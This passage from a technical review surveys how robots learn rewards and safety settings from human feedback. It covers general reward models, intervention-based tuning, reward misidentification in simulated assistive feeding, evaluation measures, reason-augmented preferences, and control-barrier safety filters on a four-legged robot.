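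Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, instead trained a general reward model on robot data. From a video and a written instruction, the model estimates the robot's progress on the task. The training set contains over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including many failed attempts.

For a successful demonstration, the researchers assume that progress rises steadily from 0 to 1. They can't assume this for a failed attempt, in which the robot may nearly finish and then drop the object. But they know that the failed attempt is worse than a successful one, and a comparison needs no more than that. A program generates the comparisons in three ways:

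- it pairs a successful attempt with a failed or less complete attempt at the same task
- it pairs a video that matches the instruction with a video of another task
- it pairs a successful video with a version that runs partly or wholly backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work

Robometer builds on a vision-language model with four billion weights. It learns to predict progress, success and which of two videos is better, all at the same time. During training, each video has eight frames, so the model can't choose the better one by length.

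Liang and colleagues tested it on 976 new trajectories from three institutions. They measured how well its scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one.

| Reward model | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, prompted to estimate progress | 0.19 |
| RoboReward-4B, trained on progress scores | 0.50 |
| Robometer, progress only | 0.31 |
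| Robometer, progress and comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.54 |
| Full Robometer | 0.64 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.64 means the model puts 82% of pairs in the right order. The comparisons helped even without failed attempts in the training data. GPT-5 mini was the best proprietary model on an earlier benchmark of robot rewards, but it is small, and newer general models may do better.

The researchers then used Robometer to improve π0, an earlier vision-language-action policy, on a real arm. Reinforcement learning adjusted the random noise from which π0 generates its motions. Robometer supplied the rewards and detected when an attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene. On a one-stage task, success rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% when RoboReward supplied the rewards. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed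 at 20% with RoboReward, which often gave the maximum reward for handling the wrong object.

Each percentage comes from 20 trials. The rise from 4 successes to 17 is too large to be luck, but a gap as large as the one between 17 and 11 would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the two reward models were equally good.

### Learning from a takeover

A person can also teach a large policy by taking over when it is about to fail. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used these interventions to tune OpenVLA, a freely available vision-language-action policy. An operator watches the robot and steers it with a spacemouse when needed. The program labels the ten actions before each takeover as bad and all other actions as good, including the operator's own.

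Their method, HAPO, needs no pairs of options. A robot that has knocked over a part can't return to exactly the same situation to try something else, so pairs of good and bad actions from the same situation are hard to collect. HAPO also has no separate reward network. Its reward for an action is

r = log(new probability of the action / old probability of the action)

where the old probability comes from the policy before tuning. Training then maximises

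λ / (1 + exp(−(r − z))) for good actions

λ / (1 + exp(r − z)) for bad actions

z measures how far the whole policy has moved from the old one. With z = 0 and λ = 1, doubling the probability of a good action raises its term from 0.50 to 0.67, and halving the probability of a bad action does the same. The curve flattens, so pushing any one action's probability to an extreme adds little.

OpenVLA divides each movement into numbered steps and predicts the numbers as if they were words. Ordinary training on words treats every wrong number alike. This is a problem specific to robots, because a small error may be harmless while a large one may break something. Xia and colleagues therefore convert the predictions back into movements and use λ to give a good action more weight if the policy's prediction is far from it, and a bad action more weight if the prediction is still close to it.

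On a real arm, they first trained OpenVLA with 100 demonstrations of fitting a square part onto a peg, then collected 20 trajectories with interventions. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Condition | Before tuning | Copying the interventions | HAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| Peg in other positions | 25% | 10% | 55% |
| Different tablecloth | 10% | 10% | 30% |
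| Different peg colour | 25% | 25% | 55% |

In the original setting, successes rose by only four in 20 trials, which could be luck. Across the three altered settings, they rose from 12 to 28 out of 60, which is much stronger evidence. In simulation, the average over four tasks rose less, from 40.5% to 48%.

The labelling rule assumes that the mistake happened just before the takeover. At 20 actions per second, the rate used in the demonstrations, ten actions last half a second, so an operator who hesitates will leave the real mistake labelled as good. In the block-fitting experiment with the Kinova arm, many people waited until the robot had almost finished moving.

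### Practising with a label for good actions

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) combined interventions with the robot's own practice on a larger scale. In its method, RECAP, people label each attempt as a success or a failure, and experts sometimes take over by remote control. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until the robot succeeds, with a large penalty for expected failure.

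The program uses these predictions to judge individual actions. Suppose the value function predicts 400 remaining steps while the robot folds a shirt. If it predicts 300 after another 50 steps, the robot is 50 steps ahead of the forecast, so the advantage is 50. If the robot instead drops the shirt and the prediction rises to 450 over those 50 steps, the advantage is −100.

The policy trains on all the data, good and bad. An extra line of text labels each action's advantage as positive if it exceeds a threshold for the task, and negative otherwise. When the robot works, the program always supplies the positive label, so the policy produces the kind of action that followed that label in training. Amin and colleagues chose this approach partly because standard reinforcement learning methods are hard to apply to policies that generate motions from noise.

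Physical Intelligence first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then had a two-armed robot practise folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. For espresso and varied laundry, successes per hour more than doubled and failures roughly halved. The laundry figures come from button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without a break. The company evaluated its own system, with human raters judging the attempts.

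RECAP always labels an expert's intervention as positive, whatever the value function predicts. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) keeps this rule in its version of RECAP for a humanoid shop robot. The rule is reasonable for trained operators but riskier for ordinary users, who sometimes step in when nothing is wrong. Amin and colleagues say that even experts' interventions are disruptive, vary in quality and can't improve subtle things such as overall speed. They use interventions mainly to fix large mistakes and rely on the robot's own practice for the rest.

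### When a model answers for the user

These systems learn mostly from whether the robot succeeded. *NORA-1.5* (2025) goes further in replacing human judgement by training a vision-language-action policy with preference rewards from a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions.

Robometer was tested on whether it ranked successful attempts above mediocre and failed ones, so the results don't show whether it shares people's preferences between two successful attempts. Its training does little to teach it those preferences, because the training program labels every expert demonstration as fully complete and generates no comparisons between two complete attempts at the same task. If one robot carries a drink over a pan and another carries it behind the pan, and both serve the customer, the training treats neither as better.

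A model that gives the same answer for every user can't reveal what a particular user wants. The mutual information between its answer and the user's weights is zero bits, because knowing the weights makes the answer no easier to predict. Users can state a preference in the instruction, for example by asking the robot to keep the cup low, but only if they know what they want and think to mention it. A comparison can reveal a preference they couldn't have put into words.

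A model that relies only on vision also misses what a person can feel. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer can't detect contact forces or an insecure grip until the effects become visible, whereas someone touching or wearing the robot would feel a hard push at once. They also didn't train it to recognise dangerous states. HAPO and RECAP take longer to learn from a correction than the cup-carrying arm, which replanned while the person was still pushing it. Both methods collect a set of attempts before they retrain the policy, so an intervention can rescue the current attempt but doesn't change the policy until later.

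The argument for automatic labels is that human labels are expensive and hard to collect at scale. Liang and colleagues argue that few robot datasets contain human preferences and that scoring failed attempts frame by frame is expensive. Having people compare each of Robometer's million trajectories just once would require half a million comparisons. At four seconds per answer, typical for Christiano's contractors, that would take over 550 hours, and longer videos would take more time. A general reward model can also score a new task without new human answers.

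Human answers can be inexpensive for a single task. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. The argument for automatic labels is therefore strongest when a robot has to learn many tasks and people agree on what they want, such as not dropping things. It is much weaker for matters of taste, where more trajectories from other people may not help.

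An engineer could use a general model to teach the robot the task and use the user's answers only for matters of taste. Robometer can adapt to new data. Further training on a dataset of robot failures and corrections raised its τ on that dataset from 0.44 to 0.79. But the dataset contained 11,000 trajectories, far more than one person could judge at home, and the test again measured task success. This result does not show whether a few dozen answers from one user would be enough to change how a large policy carries that user's coffee.

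## Assistive feeding: rewards that fit the answers and fail in use

Many of the studies above judged a learned reward by how well it predicted further answers. A reward can predict those answers well and still produce behaviour that nobody wants. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) calls this reward misidentification and studies it mainly in three simulated tasks. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoon with pieces of food to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on the patient's arm. In Reacher, a simple two-joint arm moves its tip to a target.

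The researchers simulated the preferences instead of asking people. They trained an expert policy on each task's true reward, then generated trajectories of varying quality by replacing between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. They compared every pair of trajectories, using the true reward to decide which was better. The largest dataset had 324 trajectories and therefore 52,326 comparisons, far more than anyone would give a household robot. The researchers trained a neural network to predict reward from these comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on that learned reward for a million steps.

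| Task | Held-out answers predicted correctly | Success, policy trained on the learned reward | Success, policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

These failures come from errors in the learned rewards, not from poor training of the policies. In Feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward averaged 277 under that reward, while the expert policy averaged only 124. Their true rewards were −27 and 129, respectively.

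More data raised the success rate in Feeding from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. In Itch Scratching, success never rose above about 1%.

### How a robot learns slowness

Suppose a feeding robot measures two features of a trajectory: whether the food reaches the mouth (1 or 0) and how long the attempt takes, in units of ten seconds. The person cares only about whether the food reaches the mouth, so their weights are (2, 0). In every pair the person sees, the better trajectory is also the slower one. Path A delivers the food in 20 seconds, so its features are (1, 2). Path B spills the food after 10 seconds, so its features are (0, 1).

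| Candidate weights | R(A) | R(B) | Probability of picking A over B | R(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 6 |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 12 |

All three candidates predict the answers equally well, so the robot's belief stays the same however many of these pairs it asks about. Testing the reward on new pairs of the same kind can't reveal the problem. If a program instead adjusts a single set of weights, starting from zero, each answer raises both weights by the same amount, so the program ends up with equal weights such as (1, 1).

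The robot then looks for the behaviour with the highest score. On path C, with features (0, 6), the spoon moves slowly for a minute and never arrives. With weights (1, 1), C scores 6 and A scores 3. The answers covered only attempts of 10 to 20 seconds, and within that range slowness was a good sign. Optimisation pushes the robot out of that range because the score keeps rising beyond it.

Something similar happened in the simulated Feeding task, where the true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth. The network instead learned to reward a decrease in the signed difference between their positions. The two rewards agree while the spoon is in front of the face, as it was in most of the training data. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the distance grows again while the signed difference keeps falling. The policy therefore moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind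 it.

In Reacher, the training data happened to contain slightly more states with both high speed and high reward, so the network gave joint speed a small positive weight. The robot folded its arm and spun it very fast, which earned a large score despite the small weight. The network correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach when it compared training trajectories, but none of those trajectories showed an arm spinning that fast.

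*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of failure reward confusion and relates it to a problem in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and agents learned to run to the right instead of going for the coin. Those agents received the true reward throughout, so a policy can make the same kind of mistake even when the reward is correct.

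### Four possible causes

**Irrelevant features.** The Reacher network received 13 numbers at each step, eight of which, such as the joint speeds, have no effect on the true reward. Removing all eight improved the policy greatly, and performance fell almost linearly as Tien and colleagues put more of them back. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in Feeding, because the main error there was in how the network used a relevant input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

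**Missing information.** When the researchers hid the inputs that describe the food, the Feeding policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same inputs hidden. The policy itself could manage without seeing the food, but the reward network couldn't learn what the answers were about. (The researchers don't explain why the 97% is so much higher than the 60% in the main experiment. They may have used a larger network.)

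**Noisy answers.** The researchers tried four imperfect simulated users. One answered according to the softmax model, one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, one paid more attention to the end of a trajectory, and one skipped pairs in which both trajectories were bad. Policies got much worse while test accuracy stayed high. The softmax user mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs, yet more comparisons from that user seemed to make the policy worse. Skipping pairs did harm even without wrong answers, because it left the network with fewer comparisons between bad trajectories. Test accuracy in that case was at least as high as with perfect answers to every pair.

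Performance improved steadily with network size only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher, also with the largest dataset, it rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest network. With little data, larger networks tended to do worse.

Itch Scratching remained unsolved even with more data, a larger network, perfect answers and no irrelevant features. A scratch requires contact, movement from the previous point of contact and limited force, all at the same time. The network received all the measurements it needed to recognise this, but performance improved greatly only when the researchers added a signal that directly indicated a scratch. Methods that learn rewards without given features, as on the Franka arm, could have the same problem, because a network may not combine the information in the robot's state correctly.

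### Three measures that can disagree

Researchers can evaluate a learned reward by comparing its weights with the true ones, by testing how well it predicts the user's answers, or by checking how well the robot behaves. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) argue that neither accurate weights nor good behaviour in a given situation reliably indicates how well a robot has adapted to a user. They call answer prediction an indirect measure that depends on the test questions.

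The feeding example shows how the measures can give conflicting results. The true weights are again (2, 0), the person always picks A over B, and the robot can follow A, B or C. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights.

| Learned weights | Alignment | Probability given to the person's answers | Path the robot follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.93 | C, no food |
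| (2, −1) | 0.89 | 0.73 | A, food delivered |
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.88 | C, no food |

The first set of weights scores best on both alignment and predicting answers, but a robot using it doesn't feed the patient. The robot feeds the patient only with the second set, which is the worst at predicting answers.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora give a similar example with a vehicle that must balance a short path against smooth turns. The user weights both equally, (0.5, 0.5), and a program might estimate (0.4, 0.6) or (0.6, 0.4), each of which has an alignment of 0.98 with the user's weights. On one route, the first estimate loses 0.08 of reward and the second loses 0.52. On a route to a different destination, the first loses 0.17 and the second loses nothing. Alignment can't distinguish the two estimates, and testing on only one route would favor the estimate that does worse on the other.

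This happens because many different weights can produce the same path, but a tiny further change can make the planner pass an obstacle on the other side. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that, for any alignment below 1, the loss of reward can be arbitrarily large. They also prove that nearly perfect behaviour in one situation does not guarantee anything about behaviour in another.

Those are worst cases, so they also ran simulations with the vehicle, the driving simulator and recorded trajectories of a drink-serving arm. They treated random weight vectors as users and as estimates of one another. The table shows average correlations. Relative reward is the robot's reward as a share of the best possible reward.

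| Correlation between | Vehicle | Driving | Drink serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and relative reward | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Relative reward in one situation and in others | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The correlation between alignment and relative reward varied widely around its average. In driving, it ranged from −0.39 to 0.96, depending on the user and the traffic situation. However, the random estimates include many that no sensible learning method would produce, so the correlations might be different for weights that a robot had learned. Wilde, Kulić and Smith found a much stronger link between training and new traffic situations in their driving simulations.

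Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest testing in several situations, perhaps chosen to be as difficult as possible. But alignment and relative reward both require the true weights, which nobody has for a real person. In their work on slider answers, Wilde and colleagues point out that the likelihood of a person's answers doesn't require the true weights, but that it has no direct interpretation and is mainly useful for comparing methods. The same kind of measure failed to detect the errors in Feeding.

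Another option is to measure the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced such a measure, EPIC, which doesn't require training a policy. The result depends on the choice of states. When Tien and colleagues measured EPIC distance on the comparison data, a larger network was slightly closer to the true reward than a smaller one (0.21 against 0.23). On the states that the policies reached, the larger network was further away (0.71 against 0.60). In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), Wulfe et al. compare rewards only close to their training data and report that this predicts a policy's performance much better than earlier measures. But a misidentified reward looks most accurate there. Both measures also need a true reward for comparison.

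Without one, researchers can examine the network itself. To do this, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) adapted saliency maps, which show how strongly each input affects the score. In Feeding, the effect of the spoon's relative position stayed nearly constant throughout the motion, but in a correct reward it would change sign as the spoon passed the mouth. An engineer who knows the task could notice this error before running the robot.

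The usual way to check a learned reward is to train a policy on it and have people judge the result. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that this kind of evaluation relies on human approval, as the training did, so the same mistakes may affect both. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) adds that testing only the policy that trained alongside the reward isn't enough, because some learned rewards fail when a new policy is trained on them from scratch.

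### Asking about what the robot now does

If the learned reward fails in states that the comparison data doesn't cover, one remedy is to keep the policy close to that data. Tien and colleagues trained a second network to tell the policy's states from those in the comparison data, and subtracted a penalty from the reward when the two differed. The penalty didn't help at any of the four strengths they tried. The policy found behaviour that scored well on the two networks combined, but its true performance got worse.

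The alternative is to collect answers about the behavior the policy produces. In the feeding example, a robot with equal belief in the three candidates would follow path C. Asking the person to compare A and C provides 0.62 bits of information, while asking about A and B provides none. If the person picks A over C, the robot's belief in the correct weights rises from 0.33 to 0.95.

With a neural network, this worked less well. In each round, Tien and colleagues took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with all the original ones, and continued training the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward still predicted answers accurately, but the policy still performed poorly. They describe the experiment as preliminary. Each round continued training the existing network, which may have preserved its early mistakes. Feeding also has 40 inputs, and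 correcting one misleading pattern among them can leave others in place. Christiano and colleagues also collected answers during training and got good results on simulated control tasks with far fewer comparisons, so the approach doesn't always fail.

Questions about the robot's current best behaviour can also be too similar. The weakest method in the CRED study chose questions about that behaviour. Tung and colleagues attribute its low accuracy to the fixed environment, which limited the features the person could compare.

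### Separating rival explanations

CRED itself compares the behaviours that are best under different candidate weights. In the feeding example, A is best for the weights (2, 0) and C for (1, 1), so comparing them gives the same useful question. If slow attempts always succeed in one kitchen, the program can look for a simulated kitchen where they sometimes fail.

CRED was much more accurate in simulation and with 25 people, which is good evidence for this approach when the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. But questions can only help the program choose among the candidate rewards it already has. If every candidate uses the signed difference between spoon and mouth, no question will lead the program to a reward that uses the true distance.

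An engineer can also rule out some explanations before asking anything. *Asking Smarter Questions* does this by pulling the weights of features that a language model considers irrelevant towards zero. In simulation, this step alone improved on standard active learning, though by less than the full method. It would not have helped in Feeding, because the misleading feature there was relevant.

### Attaching a reason to the answer

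People can also say which explanation is right. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to pick up a box big enough for toys. If the big box is red and the small one is blue in every comparison, the robot can't tell whether the person wants a big box or a red one. The reason "because it picks up the large box" tells the robot that the person cares about size.

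Their method, ReCouPLe, converts a trajectory into a vector φ and the reason into a vector ψ. It splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward is φ · θ, where θ represents the written task, so it also splits into two parts, one along the person's reason and one for everything else. Training requires the first part to explain the person's choice and penalises any difference between the two trajectories in the second. In the feeding example, the reason "because the food reached the mouth" would stop the program from attributing the choice to slowness. A looser version only requires the reason to account for more of the difference than everything else does.

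Hwang and colleagues tested this with simulated arms that had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always the same colour within a task, such as red for picking and blue for placing. They then swapped the colours. The table shows how often each reward ranked a pair correctly in the picking task after the swap.

| Training | No reasons | Reasons as an extra training target | ReCouPLe, strict version |
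|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, object data | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Four tasks, object data | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Two tasks, camera images | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Four tasks, camera images | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

An accuracy of 0.17 is far worse than guessing, so the network mostly followed colour. The middle column shows that reasons alone don't guarantee much improvement, because it matters how the program uses them. With four tasks and object data, ReCouPLe did worse in the pulling task, scoring 0.86 against 0.91 without reasons. But policies trained on its rewards generally succeeded more often after the colours changed.

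Not every answer needs a reason. Accuracy in the picking task was still 0.78 when three quarters of the reasons were missing. Varying the wording raised accuracy slightly, from 0.82 to 0.87.

These results come entirely from simulation, and a program generated both the answers and the reasons. In the cube tasks, the reason was always correct and always about size. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect. People may also give a reason that sounds sensible but isn't why they made their choice.

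*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lets people name their own criteria for comparing two trajectories and say which trajectory is better on each. The program learns a separate score for each criterion, so a trajectory can score higher than another on care and lower on speed.

Robots can also give explanations to people. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a Franka arm names the feature it is uncertain about and then asks for new demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* uses comparisons instead. Participants in that study rated the physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 for a separate group who had guided the arm by hand. Overall workload didn't differ significantly between the groups.

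If a robot has already learned wrong weights for irrelevant features, telling people to focus on one feature leaves the errors uncorrected, because their answers then carry no information about those features. In simulation, standard active learning levelled off at a lower level of performance with such instructions than without them.

All these remedies depend on people seeing the bad behaviour that the robot might wrongly choose, which can be dangerous to show on a physical robot. *Asking Smarter Questions* showed its trajectories in simulation because a safety filter on a real arm would have left only acceptable ones. The paper cites Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), who argue that reward models calibrated only on acceptable behaviour give too much reward to behaviour that people reject.

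## A four-legged robot: preferences within physical safety limits

A real robot may have to carry out two motions before a person can compare them, including one that nobody has approved. Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, studied this problem on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles to reach a goal. They gave it a safety filter, a program that changes dangerous commands before the robot follows them, and used a person's answers to decide how cautious the filter should be.

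Engineers can often prove that such a filter is safe if they assume the worst about every sensor and motor. But if they design every part of the system for the worst case, the robot may hardly move. Experts usually solve this by adjusting the settings by eye.

### Staying inside a safe set

The filter relies on a control barrier function, h, which gives every state of the robot a number. It is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of the safe set and negative outside it. The filter enforces the condition

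rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The closer the robot gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, and at the edge it may not approach at all. A robot that starts inside the safe set therefore stays there.

If h is the distance to the edge, the robot may approach no faster than αh. With α = 0.5, a robot walking at 0.3 metres per second, the top speed in these tests, has to start slowing down 60 centimetres from the edge. With α = 5, it can wait until it is 6 centimetres away.

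For the A1, h is the distance to an obstacle minus the radii of the robot and the obstacle, and minus a further amount if the robot is facing the obstacle. Twenty times per second, a simple controller proposes a velocity towards the goal, and the filter finds the velocity closest to the proposed one that satisfies the condition. A separate controller moves the legs to match that velocity.

The cameras may misjudge where an obstacle is, and the legs never follow a command exactly. Cosner and colleagues add safety margins for both:

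rate of change of h − φ‖g‖² − a − b‖v‖ ≥ −αh

Here v combines the commanded walking and turning speeds, and g measures how strongly they affect h. The margin φ protects against inaccurate walking, while a and b protect against errors in the measured position of the obstacle. For a robot that walks straight towards an obstacle, the condition becomes

speed ≤ (αh − φ − a) / (1 + b)

Raising φ, a or b makes the robot more cautious, and raising α lets it approach faster.

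### Comparisons and safety ratings

Few people could say what value of φ they want, but they can watch the robot walk and judge the result. After each set of trials, the user compares how well the robot performed and labels each trial safe or unsafe. The program searches 13,310 combinations of the four settings with the same line-by-line method that LineCoSpar uses for exoskeleton gaits.

It also uses ROIAL's rule for avoiding uncomfortable gaits, which is to consider only combinations whose estimated reward, minus half its uncertainty, is above zero, the boundary between unsafe and safe. Because every estimate starts at zero, this rule excludes combinations the program has no information about. After the first random trials, the search spreads outwards from settings that the user liked.

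The method uses the comparisons and labels to learn a single reward function, in which every unsafe setting scores lower than every safe one. The model therefore can't represent a user who considers a fast walk unsafe but still prefers it to a safe walk that never reaches the goal.

Earlier methods for safe exploration guarantee that the program never tries a setting below the safety threshold, but they need worst-case assumptions. Cosner and colleagues accept some unsafe trials because, they argue, the filter gives some protection with any positive settings, but their search also allowed φ, a and b to be zero. That risk seems acceptable for a slow robot among fixed obstacles, though it would be much harder to justify for an arm carrying a knife near a person.

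In 50 simulated runs with an artificial reward function, excluding settings that were probably unsafe reduced the number of unsafe trials and had little effect on how quickly the program found the best setting.

### From simulation to grass

The user first gave feedback in simulation, on 30 rounds of three trials each, with the measured obstacle positions wrong by 10 centimetres. Learning then continued on the real robot until the user was satisfied in each place, which took seven rounds in a laboratory and three on grass outdoors. The table compares the preferred settings with a cautious setting, for which the researchers estimated a and b from worst-case errors. The last column is calculated from the speed formula above.

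| Setting | α | φ | a | b | h at which the robot must stop, walking straight ahead (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case estimate | 2 | 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.485 | 0.28 |
| Preferred in simulation | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.37 |
| Preferred indoors | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Preferred outdoors | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The simulated robot stayed safe with the worst-case setting but failed to progress towards the goal. It walked between the obstacles once it used the learned setting, and it committed only minor safety violations during learning.

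Oddly, when the robot walks straight at an obstacle, it stops earlier with the learned setting than with the worst-case one. The robot with the worst-case setting may have got stuck because the large b penalises turning as well as walking. If it faces an obstacle and turns at full speed, it needs about 10 centimetres of extra clearance, compared with 2 millimetres with the learned setting, so it may be unable to turn away.

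The real robot walked between the obstacles using the preferred indoor setting, and the researchers also tried the final outdoor setting on other arrangements of obstacles. But the whole process took 120 trials, far more than most people would supervise at home. The researchers didn't compare the result with an expert's tuning or report a study with several users, so we don't know how much people would differ in how cautious they want the robot to be.

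### What the guarantee covers

The theorem behind the filter allows for imperfect walking. If the difference between the commanded and actual velocity never exceeds δ, then h never falls below

−δ² / (4αφ)

An error of size δ can lower h at a rate of at most ‖g‖δ, while the margin requires an extra φ‖g‖². The error's effect can therefore exceed the margin by at most δ²/(4φ), whatever the value of ‖g‖. Once h has fallen to the limit in the formula, the condition requires the robot to move back towards safety fast enough to cancel that excess.

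With δ = 0.2, the limit is about 6 millimetres beyond the edge for the setting preferred in simulation and 2 centimetres for the one preferred outdoors. The user chose a smaller φ on grass, which weakened this protection.

However, the theorem also requires a and b to be large enough for the possible measurement error. The minimum for b doesn't depend on α or φ. Cosner and colleagues estimated it at 0.485, but the program searched only values up to 0.05, so none of the settings it could choose meets the requirement. They acknowledge that they relax the proof's requirements to get better performance. The evidence that the final settings are safe therefore comes from the trials.

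Even with large enough margins, the theorem covers only the robot's position relative to obstacles. It assumes a limit on how far off the measured position can be, so it doesn't cover an obstacle that the cameras miss completely. It also doesn't cover falls or the force of a collision, and the researchers leave moving obstacles to future work.

### Who should set the limits?

An engineer can fix all the limits and let the robot learn preferences only within them. This keeps a careless answer from weakening the limits, and the engineer can test them before anyone uses the robot. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) combines preference learning with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how quantities such as speed change over time. In two driving scenarios, the method represented preferences about as well as other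 methods and did significantly better on safety. The researchers had not yet used the learned formula to control a car.

Fixed limits cover only the hazards that the engineer thought of, and they can be too cautious, as the worst-case setting on the A1 was. According to *CBF-RL* (2025), a robot that learns by practising with a filter on may never learn to stay within the limit by itself, so the filter has to keep running after training. A filter also hides the bad behaviour that people would need to see to correct a reward like the one in the feeding task.

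Letting users set part of the limit, as on the A1, reduces unnecessary caution. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026) divides the work differently. The surroundings determine where the barrier is, while the program learns how early and how strongly the operator should feel the robot intervene. Its condition also takes acceleration into account:

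acceleration of h + k₂ × (rate of change of h) + k₁h ≥ 0

If a vehicle approaches a flat wall at 1 metre per second and h is its distance to the wall, the filter requires braking once h is below k₂/k₁. Braking starts 2 metres from the wall if k₂/k₁ = 2 and half a metre from it if k₂/k₁ = 0.5. Users can choose gentler or later braking without moving the wall in the robot's map.

People judge risk from what they have seen. A user who has watched 120 trials without a serious accident still knows little about accidents that happen once in 10,000 trials. Also, the person who chooses the setting may not be the person the robot would hit.

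The robot can instead learn the limit itself from feedback, which helps when nobody can write the hazard down as a formula. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person only has to stop the robot when a run becomes unsafe. The program uses these stops to build a warning system guaranteed to flag a chosen fraction of future errors, using a statistical method for setting thresholds called conformal prediction. Suppose the robot has made 19 errors and the program sets the alarm at the lowest warning score among them. If the next error comes from the same conditions, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lower, so the alarm has at least a 95% chance of catching it.

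This result is useful because it requires little from the person. But the robot has to make errors before it can learn from them, and the guarantee may fail if the robot moves to another kitchen or changes its behaviour. The guarantee also limits only missed errors, so an alarm that sounded all the time would satisfy it.

Limits learned from comparisons can fit the answers for the wrong reason, as can the rewards in the feeding task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compares its method of learning limits with a version that is given the true safety costs. This is a sensible test in simulation, but it can't be done for a real home because nobody has the true costs.

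The case for a fixed outer limit is strongest for hazards that engineers can measure, such as speed and force. Users can then adjust the robot's caution within that limit. A learned warning can add protection against hazards that the fixed limits miss, but it is a poor replacement for them.

### Limits on contact

A robot that feeds or supports someone has to touch them, so its designers must limit the contact rather than use a barrier that keeps the robot at a distance.

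ISO 10218 is the International Organization for Standardization's two-part safety standard for industrial robots. *Warning! Explicit Content*, an article in the engineering trade magazine Machine Design, explains that the 2025 edition requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with a few in the 2011 edition. ANSI, the American standards institute, also lists cybersecurity requirements and a new test for the maximum force of robots in one class among the changes. According to IDEC, an automation company, the new edition replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", so the focus is on the task that the robot shares with a person.

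The new edition also incorporates ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work close to people. Machine Design expects it to become a separate standard later. The specification limits both the force and the pressure of contact. According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety company, pressure limits matter most for sharp edges and force limits for large areas of contact.

Suppose, for illustration, that the limits for some part of the body are a force of 100 newtons and a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre. A padded arm touching 20 square centimetres of skin reaches the force limit first, at only 5 newtons per square centimetre. The corner of a tool touching half a square centimetre reaches the pressure limit first, at 50 newtons.

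An engineer can convert a force limit F into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring. In a collision, the energy of motion, ½mv², compresses the spring until it stores F²/2k, so

v = F / √(mk)

where m is the effective moving mass and k is the stiffness of the body part. With F = 100 newtons, m = 4 kilograms and k = 25,000 newtons per metre, the speed limit is about 0.32 metres per second. A robot could learn any route or cup height below that speed.

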